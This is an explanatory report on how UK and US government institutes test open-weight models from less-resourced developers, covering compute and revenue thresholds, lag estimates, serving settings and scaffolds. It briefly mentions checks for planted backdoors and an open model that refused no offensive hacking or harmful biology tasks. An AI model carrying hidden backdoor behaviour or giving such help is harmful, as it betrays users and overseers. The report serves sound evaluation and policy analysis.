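# How government evaluators assess small and open-weight AI developers

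## The evaluators and the developers they assess

Several governments now employ researchers to test artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots and automated coding tools. These researchers mostly test whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. When a model comes from outside the few leading laboratories, officials also want to know how capable it is and how far it trails the best models, which evaluators usually express in months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the public work of this kind. The developers they have assessed are mostly Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

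People make plans based on estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this gap as time for cyber defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, before anyone can get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. If the estimate is too long, defenders will think they have more time than they do. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that organisations across the US economy already use them widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that near-frontier performance is one of the attractions, along with cost and customization.

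### Two institutes with little legal power

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66m in funding per financial year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing resources. Its staff test leading models before and after release. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), they pass their findings to the companies, which can then strengthen their safeguards, and they also work with national security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting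 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

CAISI is smaller and has a less settled history. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the institute into CAISI and keep it within NIST. President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), and that autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The assessments of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all use the name CAISI.

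The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its AI safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

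Like AISI, CAISI relies on developers' consent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On 3 August 2026, the White House finalized a wider framework for testing advanced models, which is also voluntary. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it.

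The two mandates differ most clearly on foreign developers. AISI describes its task as understanding advanced AI and its risks, and singles out no country. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* explicitly told CAISI to assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also told CAISI to look for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour planted in a model, and to study how closely Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points.

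In NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick credited the plan and declared that "American AI dominates." A cabinet secretary's enthusiasm for one result does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to read the methods and tables before the press release.

Unlike both institutes, the European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act. The New York Times also lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with institutes similar to AISI, though the existence of an institute is not evidence that it has measured how far any developer trails.

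### Open-weight does not mean small

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, such as a chat page or a paid connection for other software. The most capable models on AISI's cyber evaluations have consistently been closed.

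The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these options at release, because copies circulate and users can remove the safeguards.

A developer's size, meaning the resources it has, does not determine whether it releases its models openly. Meta, one of the world's largest companies, released its Llama models with open weights, and a start-up with a dozen employees can keep its model closed. A less-resourced developer is one with much less computing power, money or staff than the leading laboratories, whatever its market value.

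Z.ai shows why that last qualification is necessary. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. Its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, only slightly more than the annual budget of AISI, one of the government bodies that tested Z.ai (about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used).

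Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion on 17 July, more than 600 times its revenue of the year before. The New York Times thought Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, might soon be worth $900 billion, about 14 times as much. A high share price lets a company raise far more money than it earns from sales, and CAISI noted that Z.ai planned to do so through a second listing in Shanghai. Neither revenue nor market value shows how much computing power the company can devote to training, which more directly affects what it can build.

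DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are an unrepresentative sample of "small" developers because they are the open-weight companies closest to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Public comparisons of this kind provide little information about a university group or a ten-person company, and findings about Z.ai may not apply to either.

### What evaluators can get at

Evaluators arrange access to closed models with the laboratories that develop them. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let government staff test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations,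 including some of models that remained unreleased. AISI has similar access. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later.

Cooperation matters most when safeguards interfere with a measurement. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, and system-level safeguards are filters or monitoring that the provider adds around it. If a tester asks a closed model to write code that exploits a software flaw and a filter blocks the reply, the result doesn't show whether the model could write the code. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8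 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. It left model-level refusals active in every model, including GLM-5.2.

An evaluator may assess an open-weight model without ever speaking to its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers that CAISI managed, sending no queries to Z.ai's own service. An evaluator with the weights can also study the model's internal workings, train it further or strip out its refusals, all of which would require the laboratory's permission if the model were closed. Some of the safety research by AISI's Model Transparency team requires this kind of access.

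However, downloading a model does not give evaluators access to an engineer who knows which settings suit it, and the weights do not record how the developer trained it. It is unclear how much evaluators know about training even at closed laboratories. The New York Times wrote that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created, while AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The two statements may refer to different levels of detail.

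Evaluators are in their weakest position between an open-weight model's launch and the release of its weights. During that time they can't run the model on their own machines or count on the help that closed laboratories have agreed to give. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI first published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They explained that they had run only a selective set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single set of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

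### From a test to a number of months

Evaluators begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. FedScoop called it "essentially a standardized test for AI" in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a benchmark of 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Other benchmarks resemble a job, such as SWE-Bench Verified, which contains 489 problems from real software projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of checks.

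A model cannot do the second kind of task by producing text alone. It needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. On a programming task, the scaffold runs the model's command on a computer, returns the result and repeats until the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the limit on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it may read and write. The choice of scaffold and token budget affects the result. CAISI found that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and thinks the likely cause is differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget.

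Elicitation is the wider effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. It can be as simple as adding a short prompt. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used one from Z.ai that asked GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai had published the prompt alongside the model, so in this case CAISI did not have to ask the developer for advice.

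The lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a later model that performs about as well. A model can have a different lag for each kind of ability. CAISI judged the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the overall lag was about six months. In cyber security, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was about four months.

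The lag also depends on which models count as the frontier, because a closed model such as Mythos Preview can exist for months before the public can use anything as strong. The lag is the age of the frontier model that the developer has now matched, so it doesn't predict when the developer will match today's best model.

Under-assessment means estimating a developer's capability as lower than what its model can do in capable hands. Suppose a model released in June 2026 would match a frontier model from December 2025 if the evaluator set it up well, but a poor scaffold lowers its score to that of a frontier model from September 2025. The evaluator would then report a lag of nine months instead of six. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort at elicitation for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly. Evaluators also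 overestimate capability, for instance when a model has seen the test questions during training.

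## Deciding which developers and models to test

Neither AISI nor CAISI has enough staff to study every new model, so they have to choose which ones to test, often before anyone outside the developer has measured what a model can do. Overlooking a developer can do more damage than using a poor scaffold, which can add a few months to a measured lag. An evaluator that overlooks a developer has no estimate for its model and may publish a figure for open-weight models that leaves out the best of them.

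AISI chooses which models to test by how well it expects them to perform. Laws and official programmes determine which developers must give the government information or are subject to review, mostly based on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or whether the weights are open. These criteria don't require AISI or CAISI to test anyone, but evaluators are more likely to hear about a model early if its developer has to report it.

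### Picking the likely leader

For its public comparison of open and closed models, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber capability when it was released. It planned to test Kimi K3 for the same reason. This rule suits the comparison's purpose, because defenders only need to know about the best open-weight model available to know when attackers will be able to download a given capability.

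AISI does not explain how it identifies candidates. Before a test, the obvious clues are the developer's earlier models, benchmarks run by other people, and scores the developer measured and published itself. A company with a strong previous model will usually stand out on all three, but a newcomer may not.

If evaluators don't test the most capable open-weight model, they will overestimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four months and V4-Pro trailed it by five, so AISI would have reported a five-month lag if it had not tested GLM-5.2. That error would have been only one month, but it would be larger if an unknown company had moved well ahead of the developers AISI was watching.

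The cost of running the models is a weak reason to test so few. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack on a corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, although AISI used other hosting providers and its real costs may have differed. Staff time is probably scarcer than money. An evaluator could run a quick automated test on many new releases and save the careful work for any that do unexpectedly well.

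### The European line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber attack.

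Compute is a proxy for capability, which is the legal test. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that this level will rise as the best models improve. The definition gives no margin, so on a strict reading it excludes an open-weight model that trails the frontier by four months.

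A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. The developer may learn this before training ends, because companies plan and allocate computing power in advance. It may then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, but it has to prove this. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

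The 10^25 FLOP threshold matters more to evaluators when a model is open-weight. The EU AI Act exempts developers of many freely licensed open models from having to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP and releases its weights may therefore not have to notify the EU or provide that documentation.

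The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These include compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A designation can be based on impact instead of capability, so a very popular model could qualify even if it were less capable than frontier models. The developer may ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

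The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel raise an alert, stating the facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a majority of the members, which would be 31 of the 60. Its *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to process the alert.

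This route can identify a developer whose models fall below the compute threshold, but only once someone has grounds for suspicion. In practice, the panel will need test results, or at least user reports, before 31 experts can agree that a model from a little-known company deserves attention.

### Counting the operations in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far a well-known model can fall below the European line. The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens for dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

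DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report on the model gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Since only the active parameters do any work on a token, they are the ones to count:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

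The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. The Commission's example for the similar H100 assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. Those assumptions give about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. This differs from the earlier estimate by more than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, but both are below 10^25 FLOP.

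Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has published estimates within this range for DeepSeek's later models. It gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Under the legal count, developers must include computation that the simple formula leaves out: later rounds of training and the generation of private training data, even data they throw away. DeepSeek-V3 would have reached the threshold only if this extra computation had been at least about twice that of its main training run.

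### Revenue lines in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

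Z.ai's revenue of $105 million in 2025 was about a fifth of that. Its December 2025 model, GLM-4.7, would also have fallen far below California's compute threshold, since Epoch AI estimates its compute at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so evaluators had none to read before testing the model.

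A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies the cost of compliance. But it is a poor way to find capable developers, especially those that release open-weight models, because people who run their own copies don't have to pay the developer anything. It is also slow, since a company whose sales jump in January will not cross a threshold based on the previous calendar year's revenue until the following January.

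### The White House review leaves out open models

The US government first planned to select models by testing what they could do. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to build a classified test of cyber capability. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, the agencies would use the test to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models could then volunteer them for government review up to 30 days before release.

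The framework that followed in August does not cover open-weight models, according to people who attended White House briefings or knew what officials said there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told leading American companies on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check its wording.

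Despite the exclusion, CAISI can still download an open-weight model after release and test it, as it did with GLM-5.2. But the government loses the chance to test the model before release. Early testing would be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall released weights if tests later find something alarming. However, the review is voluntary, and a Chinese company would have little reason to give the US government an unreleased model. The exclusion therefore probably matters most for American open-weight developers, some of whom might have agreed to a review.

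The models left out also include some that refuse very little. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology. Anthropic's closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. An attacker may therefore get more help from the open model even though the closed one is more capable. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. SaferAI's result is a reason to take his proposal seriously, although Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

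### Why resources predict capability poorly

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An eight-point difference on the index is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also estimates training compute for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
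| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
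| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

All four closed models in the table are above the EU's compute threshold, and all four open-weight models are below it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one-eightieth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if Grok 4 used only a tenth of the estimated compute, that would still be more than eight times as much as Kimi K2.5 used.

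Algorithmic progress explains part of this. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a fifth of the compute that GPT-4 did and scores 20 points higher, a difference far larger than the uncertainty in either score. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a weak old model but misses a much stronger new one. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

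Developers also make models more capable through reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns to predict text. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart in April 2025. Only o3 was a reasoning model, trained this way to work through a problem before answering. It scored 147.3, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.1. The comparison is suggestive at best, because o3 also uses more computation per answer and Epoch AI has no estimate of either model's training compute.

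In principle, the European count includes reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't add it, because developers often publish the number of pre-training tokens but much less about what they did afterwards.

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes contentious when a developer uses a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service.

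The European Commission requires a developer that starts from another model's weights to add the compute used to train them to its own total. If the developer instead trains on another model's answers, it has to add only the compute used to generate those answers, not the compute used to train that model.

Generating answers with a large model can take little computation compared with the EU threshold. Suppose a developer collected 16 million answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model that used a trillion parameters on every token. At two operations per parameter, generating them would take 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the threshold.

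### The allegation against Moonshot AI

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had detected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using the accounts for distillation. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026).

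When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, White House officials said the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also suggested that Moonshot had evaded export controls on Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department was already investigating Chinese companies over such chips. AFP's report in TechCentral.ie, *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), includes no reply from Moonshot and no evidence specific to K3. Anthropic's figures are one company's account of a competitor, and they date from five months before the launch. They make it plausible that Moonshot used Claude's outputs, but they can't establish what went into K3 or how much those outputs helped.

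Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued to Congress that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation would naturally do so, since a copy can appear only after the original. But published research and similar hardware could also keep a group of companies a steady distance behind. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

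Either of the two accusations against Moonshot, if true, would make a compute filter less reliable. If the company relied heavily on distillation, even an accurate count of its compute would understate what its model can do. If it had a secret supply of advanced chips, the count would be too low. An evaluator can test K3 without settling either question, but the answers would help it guess which company will produce the next strong model. A company that depends on distillation could fall behind if American laboratories cut off access to their models, while a company could advance unexpectedly if it has more chips than evaluators know about.

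### Compute as a first filter

There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, so the government can learn about a model before anyone can run it. A rule based on test results can't be applied until the model is finished, and the results depend on the scaffold, the token budget and whether the test questions were in the training data. Compute is also a single number that developers can estimate without help. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable approach at present. It says it will keep looking for other criteria that are easy to apply, especially for smaller companies.

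A compute threshold only has to narrow the list of models to consider for testing. Most uploaded models are far too small to compete with the frontier, and a threshold excludes them with little effort. Missing a capable model is a more serious mistake than flagging a weak one, which is a reason to set the threshold lower. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would include DeepSeek-V3 and all four open-weight models in the table. Lowering the legal threshold that far would put new duties on more companies, but AISI or CAISI could use the lower figure for a private watchlist without imposing any duties, and reduce it further as training becomes more efficient.

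The watchlist would have gaps because developers don't always publish enough to estimate a model's compute. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, although both score higher than any open-weight model in the table. When a model's compute is unknown, a quick test is safer than assuming the compute was small.

The compute and revenue rules would still miss very small developers. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can do a wide range of tasks. In setting that figure, it discounted several smaller models from academic groups and research non-profits as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A model that does only one kind of task falls outside the definition regardless of its training compute. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next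 Web. A ten-person company could build something similar by training an existing open-weight model further, and these rules would probably not bring it to an evaluator's attention.

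## Running the model and drawing out its best performance

A developer fixes a model's weights at release, but the model's test scores also depend on the computers that run it, the instructions and tools it gets, and how much text it may produce before the evaluator stops it. With an open-weight model, evaluators usually make these choices without the developer's help. Most mistakes lower the score, because they are more likely to stop a model from finishing a problem it could solve than to help it solve one it couldn't. A badly prepared test therefore tends to make an open-weight developer look further behind than it is.

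### Serving the weights

Serving a model means loading its weights onto computers that answer requests. CAISI served GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, using the settings Z.ai recommends. These include temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and top_p, which restricts the choice to the more likely tokens. Other settings determine how much text the model can take in at once, how long a reply can be, how much the model reasons before answering, and whether it can still see its earlier reasoning at later steps.

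A wrong setting can lower a model's score without producing an error message. If the limit on reply length is too low, a model that reasons at length will run out of room before it states an answer and will be marked wrong. An evaluator who looks only at the final score may conclude that the problem was too hard for the model.

CAISI also had to choose a numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each of the model's parameters. The FP16 format uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Quantization converts the parameters to a format with fewer bits, which rounds each one slightly. Going from FP16 to FP8 halves the memory the model needs, but the rounding errors can add up across billions of parameters and change some answers. CAISI used the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. This is a sensible default, but anyone with enough hardware can run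 the FP16 version, so an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do would ideally test both.

To look for faults, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced Z.ai's results. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. CAISI (2026) made the same check in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only with GPQA-Diamond.

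Reproducing a developer's score rules out gross errors, such as damaged weights or badly formatted input, but it provides less reassurance about long tasks. A GPQA-Diamond question needs one answer, whereas a model working on software may take hundreds of steps and keep a growing record of what it has done. The check could miss a fault that appears only when that record gets long. Strong models also score so similarly on GPQA-Diamond that a modest loss of ability might barely change the score. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and four other models all scored between 90% and 96%.

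This check works only if the developer publishes both scores and settings. Z.ai and DeepSeek do, but a ten-person company may not, and an evaluator would then find it hard to tell whether a model scored poorly because it is weak or because it was served badly.

### Using someone else's servers

Paying a hosting company to run the model is easier than running it in-house, but the evaluator gives up control over the set-up. A host may store the weights at lower precision, accept less text at a time or add filters, and it may change any of these later. CAISI warned that testing GLM-5.2 through a hosting service might give different results from its own tests, especially for safeguards and security.

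AISI doesn't publish the precision or settings that hosting providers used to run the models in its comparison of open and closed models. If AISI and CAISI get different results for the same model, hosting is one possible reason.

This problem affected a commercial test in November 2026. A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through one provider and found that the runs relied heavily on fallback, in which requests go to a backup service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company then sent all requests to a single provider.

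Evaluators who want to serve the largest models themselves need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot released it at about 4 bits per parameter, so the download is about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run Kimi K3. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a configuration with 64 or more chips.

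These requirements also limit who can get the performance that evaluators measure. Mozilla compared open models using an index that combines several benchmarks. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had little reason to exaggerate this drawback. A lag measured with Kimi K3 on a rack of expensive chips applies to a government or company that can rent such a rack, but someone with one machine faces a longer lag.

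### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI have given no details of the hosting set-up that limited their tests of Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were released. They ran a simulated attack on a corporate network and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. CAISI's earlier tests of GLM-5.2 had also included 285 hacking puzzles. The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, although the simulated attack tested skills other than exploiting browser flaws.

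Computing power was probably scarce at the time. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that access was spotty in the first days. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* said that US export controls had left Chinese laboratories short of computing power, and expected outside hosts to add capacity once Moonshot released the weights. There is no public evidence that a shortage affected the two institutes' tests.

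Moonshot later published the weights and a technical report (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so evaluators can now repeat the work on their own servers. The July estimate is best read as provisional until they do.

### The developer's own prompt

Once the model runs properly, the evaluator has to decide how to prompt it. In CAISI's tests, a short prompt from Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, although it specified only the layout of the reply. On the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025, that is about two or three problems.

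With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without it, the model would have been roughly level with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model that scored between 90% and 93% in CAISI's tests. An evaluator who skipped Z.ai's instructions could therefore have reported a clear gap in mathematics between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that was mostly due to layout.

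The prompt may help simply because it asks for the exact answer in a labelled place, where a grading program can find it. In that case, the missing points had nothing to do with mathematical ability. Z.ai may also have used the same layout in training, which would make the model more reliable with that layout. CAISI doesn't say which explanation is right, or whether it gave the same prompt to the closed models.

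An evaluator can reasonably give every model the same prompt, which makes the comparison simple, or give each model the prompt its developer recommends, which produces results closer to what a capable user would get. The second approach is better for estimating a lag, provided that closed models also get their recommended prompts, so that the evaluator doesn't correct an error for one side only.

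### Generic and purpose-built scaffolds

For tasks that need tools, CAISI used a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model writes down what it intends to do before each call to a tool, such as a command line. CAISI used the version built into Inspect, the testing toolkit that AISI made public in 2024.

ReAct contains no advice about any particular kind of task, so the model has to do its own planning. CAISI used the same scaffold for all models to make their scores comparable, but it may not suit them all equally well. Developers may train their models on their own coding tools, and a model that has learned one way of editing files may do worse with another. This could affect closed models as much as open ones, so a generic scaffold may lower most scores without widening the gap between them.

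Small changes in set-up may also affect comparisons between open-weight models. For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted ReAct to match the benchmark's public version and let each model send up to 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that test and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the 2.6-point difference, which could come from a change in set-up, a change in scoring or chance. The difference is about a third of the eight-point lead they reported for K3 over GLM-5.2.

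A purpose-built scaffold does some of the planning for the model. A Security's scaffold divides the work among four agents, each a copy of the model with its own role, and gives them a list of leads to investigate. The company generated web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each and ran every model three times on the same 100 leads. It built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training.

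According to Infosecurity Magazine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once. The best of the five closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run.

These results come from a vendor and rest on small numbers. With 14 vulnerabilities in an application, the difference between 93% and 86% is one vulnerability. The five closed models came from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the test included no Claude model. A Security tested different models with the same scaffold, so its results don't show how many of the vulnerabilities DeepSeek's model would have found with ReAct.

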